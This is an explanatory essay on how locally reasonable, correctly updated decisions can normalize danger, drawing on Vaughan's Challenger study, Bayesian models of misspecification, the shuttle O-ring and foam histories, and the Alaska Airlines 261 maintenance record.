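# How reasonable updates can add up to normalization of deviance

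## What does it mean for reasonable steps to normalize a danger?

Normalization of deviance is the process by which a group comes to accept departures from expected performance as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term in a study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of a booster rocket, had failed. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights, and each time they and their managers at NASA had concluded that it was safe to fly again. Writers on healthcare, software engineering and, more recently, artificial intelligence have since borrowed the term.

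The case is puzzling because the separate decisions look much better than their result. Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, found that each decision in the years before the accident seemed logical and correct to the people making it. They had tests, calculations and a record of safe returns to support their decisions. Vaughan argues that if all the changes had come at once, the engineers would have had a strong, clear signal that something was wrong. They would probably have refused the final state of affairs if it had been offered at the beginning. They reached it through what Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, calls "an incremental descent into poor judgment."

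The same thing happened again at NASA, where pieces of insulating foam had struck shuttles on one mission after another before a strike destroyed Columbia and killed its crew in 2003. Vaughan writes in *System Effects* that the earlier decisions to keep flying, much like the O-ring decisions, made sense to the people who made them, and that every safe return strengthened the belief that the problem was no threat.

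### Vaughan's sense and the popular one

Vaughan first chose the accident as an example of organizational misconduct. The presidential commission had reported that NASA managers broke rules under pressure to keep to the launch schedule. She closely studied the three most controversial of the supposed violations. In the thirteenth month of the project, she discovered that the managers' actions had complied with NASA's rules, and she abandoned her hypothesis.

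She then had to explain why insiders and outsiders saw the same conduct differently. Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, reports her short answer, which is that behavior outsiders regard as deviant can become normal to the people inside an organization. "Deviance" here refers partly to the seals, which did not perform as their designers expected, and partly to outsiders' judgment of the decision to keep flying. Neither meaning requires anyone to break a rule knowingly.

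Vaughan contrasts this account with what scholars of corporate crime call the "amoral calculator," a manager who commits an offense when the likely gain outweighs the likely penalty. The two accounts imply different remedies. Heavier penalties may deter such a manager, but they are unlikely to deter engineers who believe they are doing what their profession and employer require, because those engineers do not expect to be punished.

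Popular usage has drifted back toward the cheating story. *When Cutting Corners Becomes the Norm* (Acord, 2025), a US Army safety article, applies the term to groups that tolerate unacceptable behavior. *Normalization of deviance*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives as examples drivers who speed to keep up with traffic and teachers who let everyone hand in work late. Even Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, which quotes Vaughan at length, describes the deviations at NASA as departures from safety protocols. An essay by Johann Rehberger applies the term to AI, particularly to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system will read. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a short post about Rehberger's essay, the software developer Willison (2025) asks whether anyone will care about the weakness if no attack causes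 spectacular economic harm. Willison explains the term in its wider sense, in which organizations that get away with ignoring safety protocols or relaxing their standards build the unsafe attitude into their culture.

The wider usage has some justification. Vaughan thinks the same process may help to explain real offenses, citing a classic study of price-fixing in the heavy electrical equipment industry. The executives knew they were breaking the law, but they were following the norms of their industry and did not see themselves as deviant. Still, people who break a rule usually know which one they have broken, so reminding them of it at least addresses the problem. NASA's engineers had no broken rule to warn them. According to Vaughan, following every procedure reassured them that their assessments of risk were correct. We need a theory of how evidence changes belief to explain this harder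 case, in which people act in good faith and follow the rules.

### A single update

Bayes' rule, the standard mathematical account of learning from evidence, tells an observer how far to shift belief between two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, after seeing some evidence e. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* gives it in terms of odds:

P(H₁)/P(H₂) × P(e | H₁)/P(e | H₂) = P(H₁ | e)/P(H₂ | e)

The first fraction is the prior odds, or how much more probable the observer considered H₁ than H₂ before seeing the evidence. The second is the likelihood ratio, or how much more probable the evidence is if H₁ is true than if H₂ is true. Multiplying them gives the posterior odds, which represent the observer's updated belief. These become the prior odds for the next piece of evidence.

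Suppose a company releases new versions of a product, and a safety officer thinks the chance of an accident per release is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. The prior odds are then 1 to 1, and the officer's overall estimate of the chance of an accident at the next release is 5.5%. The release goes out without an accident. That outcome has a probability of 0.99 under the low rate and 0.90 under the high rate, so the likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, and the odds in favor of the low rate rise to 1.1 to 1. The officer's confidence in the low rate rises from 50% to about 52%, and the estimated chance of an accident next time falls from 5.5% to 5.3%.

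That change is rightly small, because both hypotheses made a quiet release likely. An accident would have moved the odds tenfold in the other direction, and it would take about 24 quiet releases to undo that. The officer should become slightly less worried after a quiet release, and doing so is not complacent.

But the officer has considered only two possibilities. An observer's model class is the set of all hypotheses to which the observer gives any probability. It is misspecified when it doesn't include the process that actually produces the data. Misspecification need not come from stupidity or bias. In *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, a survey of the economic theory, Esponda and Pouzo (2026) note that people also adopt simplified models deliberately, because the real environment is too complex to represent.

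Bayes' rule cannot fix the omission because it works by multiplying, so a hypothesis that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. The rule only moves belief among the hypotheses already in the class. In the long run, belief tends to gather on the one that fits the data best, whether or not that hypothesis is true.

### The estimate and the standard

A group that has "come to accept" a danger may have lowered its estimate of the risk, or it may have raised its standard, the amount of risk it is willing to bear. Bayes' rule applies only to the estimate, since evidence alone cannot settle how many accidents are too many. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) define a risk threshold as the level of exposure that a society or individual is willing to withstand. They write that early risk analyses of nuclear systems set thresholds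 that engineers still use for safety-critical technology, while governments have yet to agree on any for AI.

A company's estimate of a risk can fall while its limit on acceptable risk stays the same. For example, the safety officer's company might begin with small trial releases and permit general sale only when the estimated chance of an accident is below 5%. After three trials without an accident, the estimate falls to 4.9% and sales begin, although neither the limit nor the product has changed.

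A commenter on *Normalization of deviance* gives an example in which people could lower their standard without changing their estimate of the danger. A hospital has too few staff to treat every patient and complete the paperwork, so the doctors leave some fields blank. They may think an incomplete record is just as dangerous as before, but accept the danger so they can treat everyone. Another commenter replies that this can be a fair trade, as long as the hospital recognizes that it has accepted a lower standard of care.

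At NASA, the estimate of danger and the standard for accepting it became hard to separate. Before the first shuttle flight, the agency had acknowledged that some risk would remain after engineers had done all they could, and it required them to decide whether that remaining risk was acceptable. Vaughan found the words "acceptable risk" on the assessments of many shuttle parts besides the boosters. Accepting some risk was therefore ordinary procedure, but the amount of damage that counted as acceptable changed. The first decision to accept damage set a numerical engineering standard, and a successful flight turned that standard into a precedent. According to a commenter on *Normalization of deviance*, each round of review compared new damage with the outcome of the previous round instead of the original requirement. Safe returns made a given amount of damage look less dangerous, and the permitted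 amount grew.

The limit on acceptable damage depends both on how much risk people will tolerate and on how much risk they think the damage carries. If they come to believe that deeper damage is harmless, they can raise the limit without becoming more willing to lose a crew. An outsider who sees only the limit will say that standards have slipped, and the engineers will sincerely answer that they have learned something about the seals.

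### The argument

Such learning could go wrong even if the observer makes no mistake in updating. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion, in which "alarm" means the observer's estimate of the danger.

1. Each update is correct, given the observer's model class.
2. The model class omits the true hazard.
3. The omitted hazard produces little visible evidence before it strikes.
4. Therefore, correct updating can lower alarm as danger grows.

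The safety officer's numbers show that this can happen. Suppose the true accident rate starts at 0.1% and doubles with every release, perhaps because each version puts more strain on some part that nobody inspects. The officer still divides belief between a constant rate of 1% and a constant rate of 10%. If the first six releases have no accidents, the figures are as follows.

| Before release | Officer's estimate of an accident | True chance of an accident |
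|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| 7 | 4.2% | 6.4% |

For the first six releases the officer is too worried, so the falling estimate gets closer to the truth. By the seventh the officer is not worried enough. The officer sees no sign of this change, and the update after the sixth release follows the same rule as the update after the first.

Each premise is open to challenge. An update can be correct given the model class and still not be reasonable. In the models that Esponda and Pouzo survey, the agents by assumption never consider that their model might be wrong, and a critic can fairly reply that a careful person would. The second premise alone may cause only a small error. If the true rate were a steady 2%, the officer's model class would still omit it, but the officer would end up believing in 1%. The third premise doesn't fit Challenger well,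 because the boosters came back with visible damage. But how much evidence people see depends partly on what they are prepared to see, and Vaughan replies that the evidence looked different before the accident. Flights with damage were followed by flights with little or none, some incidents seemed too unusual to recur, and others became so frequent that engineers took them as a sign that the machine was working as predicted.

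The conclusion is only that correct updating *can* lower alarm while danger grows. It leaves open how often this happens, and the premises do not imply that any danger is growing. Often a quiet record does reflect low danger. If the officer's product really has an accident rate of 1%, the same six quiet releases produce the same decline in alarm, and the decline is justified. The LessWrong commenter who described NASA's moving comparison makes this point about organizations generally, saying that the process that normalizes deviance is also the one by which people usefully correct their picture of the world.

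A decline in alarm doesn't by itself prove that a product is safe or that it is heading for disaster. Six releases in a row without an accident have a probability of 94.1% if the accident rate is a steady 1%, and 93.8% if the rate starts at 0.1% and doubles with each release. The likelihood ratio is about 1.003, so someone who had considered both possibilities would have learned almost nothing about which one they faced.

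## How did NASA come to accept damaged O-rings?

Each of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters was a stack of steel cases. The lower edge of one case, the tang, slid into a U-shaped slot, the clevis, in the upper edge of the case beneath it, and 177 steel pins locked them together. Two rubber O-rings ran around the booster inside this joint. The primary O-ring had to keep the burning fuel's hot gas from escaping, and the secondary O-ring was a backup. A layer of putty shielded both from the heat. Engineers expected the pressure at ignition to push the putty outward, compress the air behind it and force the primary ring into the gap between tang and clevis, sealing the gap.

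Engineers called these joints field joints because workers assembled them at the launch site. A similar joint connected the booster to its nozzle. The nozzle joints suffered damage more often, but the failure of a field joint destroyed Challenger. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *Report to the President* (1986), neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the O-rings at all, so the original standard allowed no damage.

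### A joint that opened under pressure

In 1977 Thiokol tested the strength of a steel motor case by filling it with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. The steel held. Thiokol had calculated that pressure would close the gap in the joint, but the tang and clevis bent apart by as much as 0.052 inches and compressed the O-rings less. Engineers called this joint rotation. If the gap opened far enough, the secondary ring would lose contact with the metal and could no longer serve as a backup.

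Thiokol's engineers did not think rotation would cause serious trouble. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, disagreed. One of them, Leon Ray, reported in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. Ray repeated the objection in stronger terms in two memos, which his colleague John Miller signed in January 1978 and January 1979. Ray also showed the data to an O-ring manufacturer, whose staff said the gap was larger than any in their experience. NASA kept the design but used larger O-rings and thicker shims to tighten the fit.

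In November 1980, NASA rated the joint "Criticality 1R," meaning that its failure could destroy the shuttle but that it had a backup, the secondary O-ring. In the same entry, the agency acknowledged that nobody knew whether the backup would work once the pressure passed 40% of its expected maximum. After more tests, Marshall removed the "R" in December 1982, formally recording that the joint could not rely on its backup. A program rule required a backup, so headquarters signed a waiver on March 28, 1983, a week before the next launch. Several of the managers responsible for the joint still trusted the secondary O-ring. Glynn Lunney, a former shuttle program manager who took part in approving the waiver, later testified that he had assumed the ring would still work most of the time.

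### 1981 to 1984: damage that came and went

Hot gas first damaged an O-ring in flight in November 1981, on the shuttle's second mission. It eroded a primary ring in a field joint to a depth of 0.053 inches, the deepest erosion ever found on a primary ring in a recovered field joint. Thiokol blamed small holes in the putty, which could focus a jet of gas on one spot, and began testing other ways of applying the putty. The top-level review before the third mission did not cover the damage.

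The next two years seemed to confirm that the trouble was minor. Heat reached the nozzle rings on one mission in 1983, but engineers found no more eroded O-rings on the boosters they recovered from flights before 1984. Vaughan uses the term "mixed signal" for a warning followed by clean flights, which convince engineers that they have found and fixed the cause. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, she says NASA's engineers tested the joint after the first damage and thought they knew what had happened.

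An engineer in 1983 could reasonably have inferred that erosion was an occasional fault in the putty. But the flights without erosion did not justify any confidence in the joint itself, because it still opened under pressure and the engineers at Marshall and Thiokol disagreed about how far it opened.

Erosion returned in February 1984, on the tenth mission, in one field joint and one nozzle joint. This time Thiokol filed a problem report. Its engineers calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. Headquarters approved the next flight on March 30, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion." The designers had never expected this damage, but it now had a permitted maximum. The signals then became mixed again, as a mission in August 1984 had erosion in a field joint and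 a nozzle joint, and the two after it had none.

### January 1985: damage with an unusual cause

On January 24, 1985, NASA launched a shuttle with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest so far. Hot gas got past the primary rings in two field joints. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who inspected them, found the grease behind the rings as black as coal, along an arc of 80 degrees in one joint and 110 degrees in the other. This was worse than the earlier field-joint damage, in which gas had burned a notch in a ring that had already sealed. This time the gas flowed past rings that had not sealed yet, which erodes the rubber much faster. Boisjoly described a race between the ring sealing and the gas eroding it.

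In February Thiokol told Marshall that the cold had made the leak more likely and that the next flight could behave the same way. It also called the cold the worst temperature change in Florida's history, and judged the condition "not desirable but ... acceptable." Vaughan calls an event like this a weak signal because it falls outside the limits that engineers have come to accept, but arises in circumstances so unusual that they don't expect it again.

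That was a fair reason not to ground the shuttle in the spring, but it didn't justify launching in even colder weather. Thiokol soon had laboratory evidence against doing so. Its engineers compressed O-rings, moved the metal away at about the speed of an opening joint, and timed how long the rubber took to touch it again. At 100°F the ring never lost contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when they stopped the test.

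Thiokol made a still more serious discovery in June, when it took apart a nozzle joint from an April mission and found that the primary ring had never sealed. The ring had lost 0.171 inches of rubber, nearly twice the calculated maximum. The secondary ring had held back the gas but lost 0.032 inches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, later explained that the calculation assumed the primary ring would seal. In Mulloy's account, this ring could never have sealed, and the leak test before launch had missed the fault because the putty held back the test air. A stronger test, at 200 pounds per square inch instead of 100, would blow through the putty and expose a bad ring.

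This was a specific cause with a specific remedy, so it too could seem like a weak signal. The astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the Commission, objected to Mulloy that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the similar analysis for the field joints should at least have been suspect. Her objection is hard to answer because the 0.090-inch limit applied only if the primary ring sealed, and that was now in doubt.

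### 1985: damage on almost every flight

Vaughan says a signal becomes routine when it occurs so often that the repetition itself reassures engineers. The signs of heat or erosion in the nozzle joints in 1985 fit this description. They appeared on eight of the nine missions between the cold launch of January 1985 and Challenger's last flight.

The engineers attributed the rising frequency to the stronger leak test, and they were probably right. The test ensured that the primary ring could hold pressure, but it also blew holes in the putty, and hot gas later reached the ring through those holes. The Commission found that O-ring problems in nozzle joints rose from 12% of flights to 56% when NASA doubled the original test pressure, and to 88% when it doubled the pressure again. Mulloy and Thiokol engineer Brian Russell testified that they knew of the connection.

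Someone who knew this could reasonably conclude that damage was more frequent because the test was harsher, not because the joint was weakening. But this explanation covered only how often gas reached the rings. It didn't show how a ring would perform in the cold, or whether the secondary ring would hold if the primary failed.

### The repeating cycle

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015; first published in 1996) traces the normalization of deviance at NASA through a repeating cycle of five steps: a signal of potential danger, an official act acknowledging it, a review of the evidence, an official act accepting the risk, and a launch. Three rounds from the O-ring history show the pattern.

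| Step | February 1984 damage | January 1985 damage | April 1985 damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Gas erodes primary rings in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Gas passes the primary rings in two field joints | A primary nozzle ring never seals and the secondary erodes |
| Acknowledgment | Thiokol files a problem report | Mulloy orders a summary of all past erosion | Mulloy places a formal constraint on launches |
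| Review | Engineers compare the predicted maximum with a laboratory test | Thiokol points to record cold and past erosion data | Engineers blame the weaker leak test |
| Acceptance | Headquarters approves the next flight on March 30 | Headquarters approves the next flight on February 21 | Mulloy waives the constraint in July |
| Launch | April 6, 1984 | April 12, 1985 | July 29, 1985 |

Each acceptance became the starting point for the next review. In February 1985, the chart for headquarters described the new damage as an acceptable risk and cited the March 1984 review in support. Marshall's longer briefing had described the damage as consistent with earlier erosion. By the summer, Mulloy was asking at each review whether the latest damage lay within NASA's "experience base," which grew each time a shuttle returned safely with damaged rings.

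Commission member Robert Hotz suggested to Mulloy that NASA's criteria for flying had risen along with the damage. Mulloy agreed that this was true in the case where the primary ring had failed.

### Production and secrecy

The cycle depended on people who were willing to keep launching shuttles while they studied the problem, and on supervisors who did not stop them. Vaughan attributes that willingness to what she calls the culture of production. Political and budget decisions in Washington had added demands for efficiency and punctuality to NASA's older engineering culture, and the agency needed to keep its schedule to secure its yearly funding from Congress. NASA still stopped flights to repair clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but it would not delay them for a full analysis of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to be tolerating.

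The O-ring history offers some support for this. NASA chose Thiokol in 1973 mainly for its low cost, although NASA's evaluators had ranked the company last of four on design and development. Two NASA officials told investigators that headquarters signed the 1983 waiver so that the next mission could fly, though the official who signed it denied that the two were connected.

She explains the supervisors' behavior by structural secrecy, meaning that the way an organization divides its work can hide how serious a problem is, even when nobody is concealing anything. Before each launch, NASA held a four-stage Flight Readiness Review. Contractors reported to the project managers at Marshall, who reported to the shuttle program's managers in Houston and then to headquarters. Reviewers at each stage could question those below them but depended on them for data and analysis. The safety staff were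 in a similar position because their money and authority came from the organization they were checking.

Information about the O-rings was lost on its way up to NASA's senior managers. In the reviews of early 1985, Marshall's project office heard an 18-page briefing on the January damage that named low temperature as a concern, but headquarters saw only one page, which didn't mention temperature. The launch constraint of July 1985 never reached the program's managers in Houston or the officials at headquarters. According to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program's manager, the booster project also didn't log erosion as an anomaly, so it never appeared in the system for tracking anomalies from flight to flight.

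But on August 19, 1985, Thiokol and Marshall did brief headquarters officials on every known case of O-ring damage. The Commission considered that briefing detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight. Vaughan's idea can partly explain the failure, because the presenters also said it was safe to keep flying, and the officials depended on them to interpret the evidence. But in the same presentation, they described the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint as the most critical problem, so her idea can't fully excuse the failure.

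### The teleconference

On the afternoon of January 27, 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature in Florida would fall to about 22°F overnight and reach only 26°F by the planned launch time. That evening they held a teleconference with NASA managers at Marshall and at the launch site. Boisjoly and others argued that the primary ring would move into place more slowly in the cold, and that by the time it failed, the secondary ring might be unable to seal. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature on any previous flight.

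The NASA managers challenged the evidence. Somebody pointed out that hot gas had also passed a primary ring in October 1985, at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the January 1985 damage was much worse, but had no figures to show how much difference the cold made. Mulloy cited two tests at 30°F in which an O-ring had sealed in time, though in a test device rather than an actual joint. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, was "appalled" by the recommendation but refused to launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy objected to setting a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one, and remarked that such a limit might delay the shuttle until April.

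Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, repeated their objections until they saw they were not persuading anyone. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then said the group had to make a management decision and told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat." Four managers made the decision. Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching, arguing in part that the primary ring could survive three times the worst erosion so far. When a NASA manager asked for other views, nobody on the line dissented.

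Late that night Mulloy and a superior, Stanley Reinartz, called Aldrich about rough seas that might prevent ships from recovering the boosters. They did not mention the O-rings. Challenger lifted off at 11:38 the next morning with a joint temperature that the Commission put at 31°F.

### Flawed decision, mistake or gamble?

The Commission blamed a serious flaw in the decision-making process. It concluded that managers had waived launch constraints at the expense of safety, that Marshall tended to keep problems to itself, and that Thiokol's management had reversed its position to accommodate a major customer. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared the earlier decisions to "a kind of Russian roulette," in which each safe flight became a reason to lower the standard for the next.

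Vaughan accepts much of this chronology but disputes what the decisions meant to the people who made them. Mulloy testified that a launch constraint obliged managers to present the problem at the next readiness review and show that the earlier reasons for flying still held. An outsider could mistake waiving a constraint for overriding a ban. Vaughan concluded from such procedures that the accident came from "mistake, not misconduct." She also argues that the Commission's findings on the O-ring decisions put too much weight on individual managers and too little on the budgets and organization that shaped their choices, so the remedy of replacing the managers left the main causes in place.

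The evidence that everyone believed in what they were doing is clearer than the evidence that they followed the rules. A 1980 Marshall letter allowed managers to lift a constraint if they had sufficient grounds to conclude that the problem would not happen on the coming flight. The stronger leak test arguably gave them grounds to rule out a ring that could not seal, but they fully expected more erosion. NASA also required Marshall to report constraints to the program's managers in Houston, which it did not do. On the night before the launch, Mulloy thought his own level had resolved the O-ring question. Aldrich later testified that the rules clearly required managers to pass critical problems upward.

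Some of the record supports a harsher interpretation, that managers knew the danger and gambled. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Thiokol's management in writing that a field-joint failure could kill a crew. In October a colleague, Robert Ebeling, opened a report on the slow progress of repairs with the word "HELP!" In December Russell asked for the O-ring problem to be closed in the tracking system, although no one had fixed it. He later explained, "Because I was asked to do it." The remark about April and the talk of hats suggest that schedule and customer relations influenced the decision on the final night.

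But people can badly want a launch without believing it will probably kill the crew. Hardy refused to overrule Thiokol, which would be strange if he had decided to gamble. The Commission found, from testimony and letters written at the time, that the managers at Marshall believed they had ample margin to fly with eroded O-rings. This finding is the best evidence for Vaughan's account, because it comes from the investigators whose conclusions she rejects. It also weakens the comparison with Russian roulette, because people who play Russian roulette know they could die.

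According to Discover's *Looking Back at the Challenger Disaster*, the dominant explanation before Vaughan's book was groupthink, the tendency of a close group to suppress doubt. Groupthink fits the silence at the end of the teleconference but not the hours of open argument before it.

The remaining dispute is over whether the decisions were locally rational, meaning reasonable given the information, goals and rules that people had at the time. Vaughan holds that people's choices usually are. Boisjoly's testimony unexpectedly supports her view for the flights before 1985. He said he had felt comfortable flying under normal conditions because tests showed that the secondary ring kept contact with the metal for the first 170 milliseconds.

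Her case is weaker for 1985. In February of that year, NASA accepted the field-joint damage partly because of "redundancy," more than two years after ruling that it could not rely on a backup seal in that joint. No test in the meantime had settled whether it could. The engineers also knew the temperature for every flight but never compared the flights that had damage with those that didn't. They could have noticed both problems at the time from their own records.

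The final decision is the hardest to defend as locally rational. Mulloy had justified flight after flight by arguing that the damage stayed within NASA's experience. Thiokol's engineers asked NASA to apply the same test to temperature, and no shuttle had flown with its O-rings below 53°F. Lund testified that Marshall had always made Thiokol prove that a booster was ready to fly. That evening, Thiokol's managers found themselves trying to prove that it would fail, and they approved the launch when they could not.

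## Why does cutting a safety margin after each success seem sensible?

A success is usually some evidence of safety, although Richard Feynman, in an appendix to the Rogers Commission report, objected that NASA was treating its past flights as such evidence. An organization that learned nothing from success would spend heavily on guarding against dangers it had no reason to fear.

In *Challenger*, the management scholars Starbuck and Milliken (1988) tried to explain how learning from success can end in disaster. Their account concerns the safety margin, the gap between the conditions a system meets and those at which it fails. People who run a working system keep adjusting it to cut costs or increase output. Starbuck and Milliken call this fine-tuning (unrelated to the fine-tuning of AI models) and argue that it lowers the chance of success until something serious breaks.

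### What one success says about the next

Starbuck and Milliken describe three theories that people may hold about how a success affects the chance of another. Some people think it has no effect, as with rolls of a fair die. Others think it makes another success less likely, because successful people grow careless, while people who have just failed look for the cause and fix it. Still others take success as a sign of skill and sound equipment, so they expect more success.

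A long run of successes draws decision-makers toward this last, optimistic theory, as does acclimatization, or gradually getting used to a hazard. The theory is often right, since a bridge that has carried traffic for twenty years deserves more trust than one that opened yesterday. That record justifies the owners' confidence as long as they leave the bridge alone. But if they use that confidence to justify heavier trucks, the twenty years become much weaker evidence that the bridge is safe.

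### The cost of unused margin

An engineer who doesn't know exactly how strong a part must be is supposed to make it stronger than seems necessary. A manager is supposed to find things the organization pays for but doesn't use, and after many successes the extra strength looks like one of them. The engineer usually cannot name an occasion when it was needed. Engineers learn from the same successes, so they may well agree to the cut.

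The manager has a point, because unused margin is expensive. A stronger part may be heavier, which reduces how much cargo an aircraft can carry, and an aircraft in the maintenance hangar earns nothing. Suppose that trimming a margin saves a company $1 million a year and adds 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of an accident. If an accident would cost $100 million, the added risk costs an average of $100,000 a year, and the company should trim the margin. If an accident would cost $5 billion, the added risk costs an average of $5 million a year, and the company should keep the margin. But in both cases, there is a 99.9% chance that trimming would save the company $1 million that year without causing an accident.

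The safety researcher Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models*, describes this as an imbalance in feedback. A company can measure the time or money it has saved almost at once, but it has no comparable measure of the safety it has given up. If a plane lands without incident, the decision to cut the margin seems to have been safe.

### Experiments without controls

Each cut to a safety margin is in effect a badly designed experiment on a working system. A proper experiment would compare the system with and without the cut, change one thing at a time, and run long enough to detect a difference. Suppose a cut raises the chance of failure from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 per run. The system would still have a 90% chance of completing ten runs without failing, and the company would need 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it makes another cut after ten runs, it will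 probably never find out how much the first one raised the risk.

Dekker finds a series of this kind behind the crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which fell into the Pacific in January 2000, killing all 88 people aboard. On the MD-80 aircraft, a motor turned a long screw inside a nut to tilt the horizontal tail. Without enough grease, the nut's thread would wear away and the pilots would lose control. Following the manufacturer's original advice would have meant grounding a typical plane for greasing every few weeks. Over the years, committees of regulators, manufacturers and airlines lengthened that interval. With the regulator's agreement, the airline also measured the wear less often.

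| | Flight hours between greasings | Flight hours between wear checks |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's early advice | 300–350 | 3,600 |
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1988 | 1,000 | 6,400 |
| 1996 | 2,550 | 9,550 |

Each extension was modest, and according to Dekker none broke a rule. Mechanics did not have to record the wear they measured, so the airline had no trend to examine. At the accident plane's last check, in 1997, mechanics found the wear exactly at the permitted limit. They checked again, got a better reading and returned the plane to service.

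The longer interval may not have caused the crash by itself. The recovered screw showed no sign of adequate greasing at the previous scheduled time, so it may have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease. But on the 1985 schedule, one missed greasing would have left it without fresh grease for only 1,400 hours. The short interval had looked wasteful because it protected against a mistake mechanics seldom made.

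### One record, two models

Whether a run of successes should reassure people depends on how they think failures arise. For example, a crane cable might hold 50 tons, then hold six more times in a row as its operators add 5 tons at each lift.

Model A treats every lift as a draw with the same unknown chance of failure, p. At first the operators consider every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If the failure rate is p, then n successes in a row have probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Bayes' rule turns the uniform prior into a probability density of (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ, and the average value of p under that density is

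chance of failure at the next lift = 1/(n + 2).

This is a case of the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace derived in the eighteenth century. The estimate falls with every success.

In Model B, the cable instead has a fixed breaking load that the operators don't know. They initially consider every value from 0 to 100 tons equally likely. Since the cable has held 50 tons, its breaking load must be between 50 and 100 tons, so a lift of 55 tons has a 5/50, or 10%, chance of breaking it. After the cable has held x tons, the chance that it breaks at the next 5-ton increase is 5/(100 − x), which rises with every success.

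| Successful lifts above 50 tons | Next load | Chance of failure, Model A | Chance of failure, Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 tons | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 60 tons | 33% | 11% |
| 2 | 65 tons | 25% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 70 tons | 20% | 14% |
| 4 | 75 tons | 17% | 17% |
| 5 | 80 tons | 14% | 20% |
| 6 | 85 tons | 12.5% | 25% |

Under Model B, the successes still give the operators good reason to think the cable is stronger than they had supposed, and their average estimate of its breaking load rises from 75 tons to 90. But they have also raised the load from 50 tons to 80, so the average margin has shrunk from 25 tons to 10, and they are in more danger at the next lift.

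Model A starts at 50% because it ignores everything before the first raise. If the operators had reached 50 tons in ten successful lifts and Model A counted them, its estimate would start at 1 in 12, about 8%, and fall to 1 in 18, under 6%, after six more successes. Suppose a cautious operator gives the two models equal weight at 50 tons. The six further successes have a probability of 65% under Model A and 40% under Model B, so they shift the odds by about 1.6 to 1 toward Model A, which gives the lower estimate of failure. Yet the operator's overall estimate of failure at the next lift should rise from 9% to 13%, because Model B still has a weight of 38% and its estimate has risen sharply.

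The rise in Model B depends on its assumption about the breaking load. If every extra 5 tons carried a 10% chance of failure no matter how much the cable had already held, the chance would stay at 10%. It could even fall if some cables might be enormously strong. For example, suppose a cable that has held 50 tons has a probability of 50/x of holding x tons. The chance of failure then drops from 9% at the first step to 6% at the seventh. We can't tell from the successes alone which assumption is right. Engineers often have other reasons to expect a limit, such as the known strength of steel, and the rising figures become more appropriate as the load gets closer to that limit.

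Model B also implies that the operators could stop at 80 tons and face no risk, since the cable has already held that load. *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2025) studies the same structure in a resource, such as a forest, that collapses if its reserves fall below some unknown level. The owner risks collapse, and learns more about where the limit is, only when reserves fall to a new low.

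### When each model fits

Model A is right when the system and its conditions stay the same, because past runs are then a fair sample of future ones. Model B is better when each run goes further than any before it, for example with a heavier load or a longer gap between greasings. Years of safe flying on a 1,200-hour greasing schedule are good evidence that the schedule is safe, but much weaker evidence that a 1,600-hour schedule would be.

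People often keep relying on their record after conditions have changed. In *The Paradox of Success*, Audia, Locke and Smith (2000) studied American airlines and trucking companies over the ten years surrounding deregulation. The more successful a company had been, the more it kept to its old strategy afterward, and this persistence hurt its performance. In a laboratory experiment, past success made people more confident in their strategies and less inclined to seek information from critics. The study concerns business strategy, not physical danger, but an operator who keeps applying Model A to a changed system makes the same mistake.

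A change that makes past successes a poorer guide to future risk may be easy to miss. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) describes how NASA stopped using Freon to apply the shuttle's insulating foam, to comply with a federal directive. More debris then struck the shuttle, and the estimated risk of losing a crew rose by about 80%, although NASA had not been trying to trim a margin.

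Even where Model A fits, it justifies less confidence than people tend to draw from it. After 24 shuttle flights without a loss, the rule of succession gives a 1 in 26 chance of a loss on the next. Feynman reported that NASA's management put the risk at about 1 in 100,000. The rule would give that figure only after 99,998 flights without a loss. Benjamin and colleagues cite a retrospective estimate of 1 in 12 for the first flight, which uses what NASA learned from both shuttle disasters. If the risk stayed at that level, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was about 12%.

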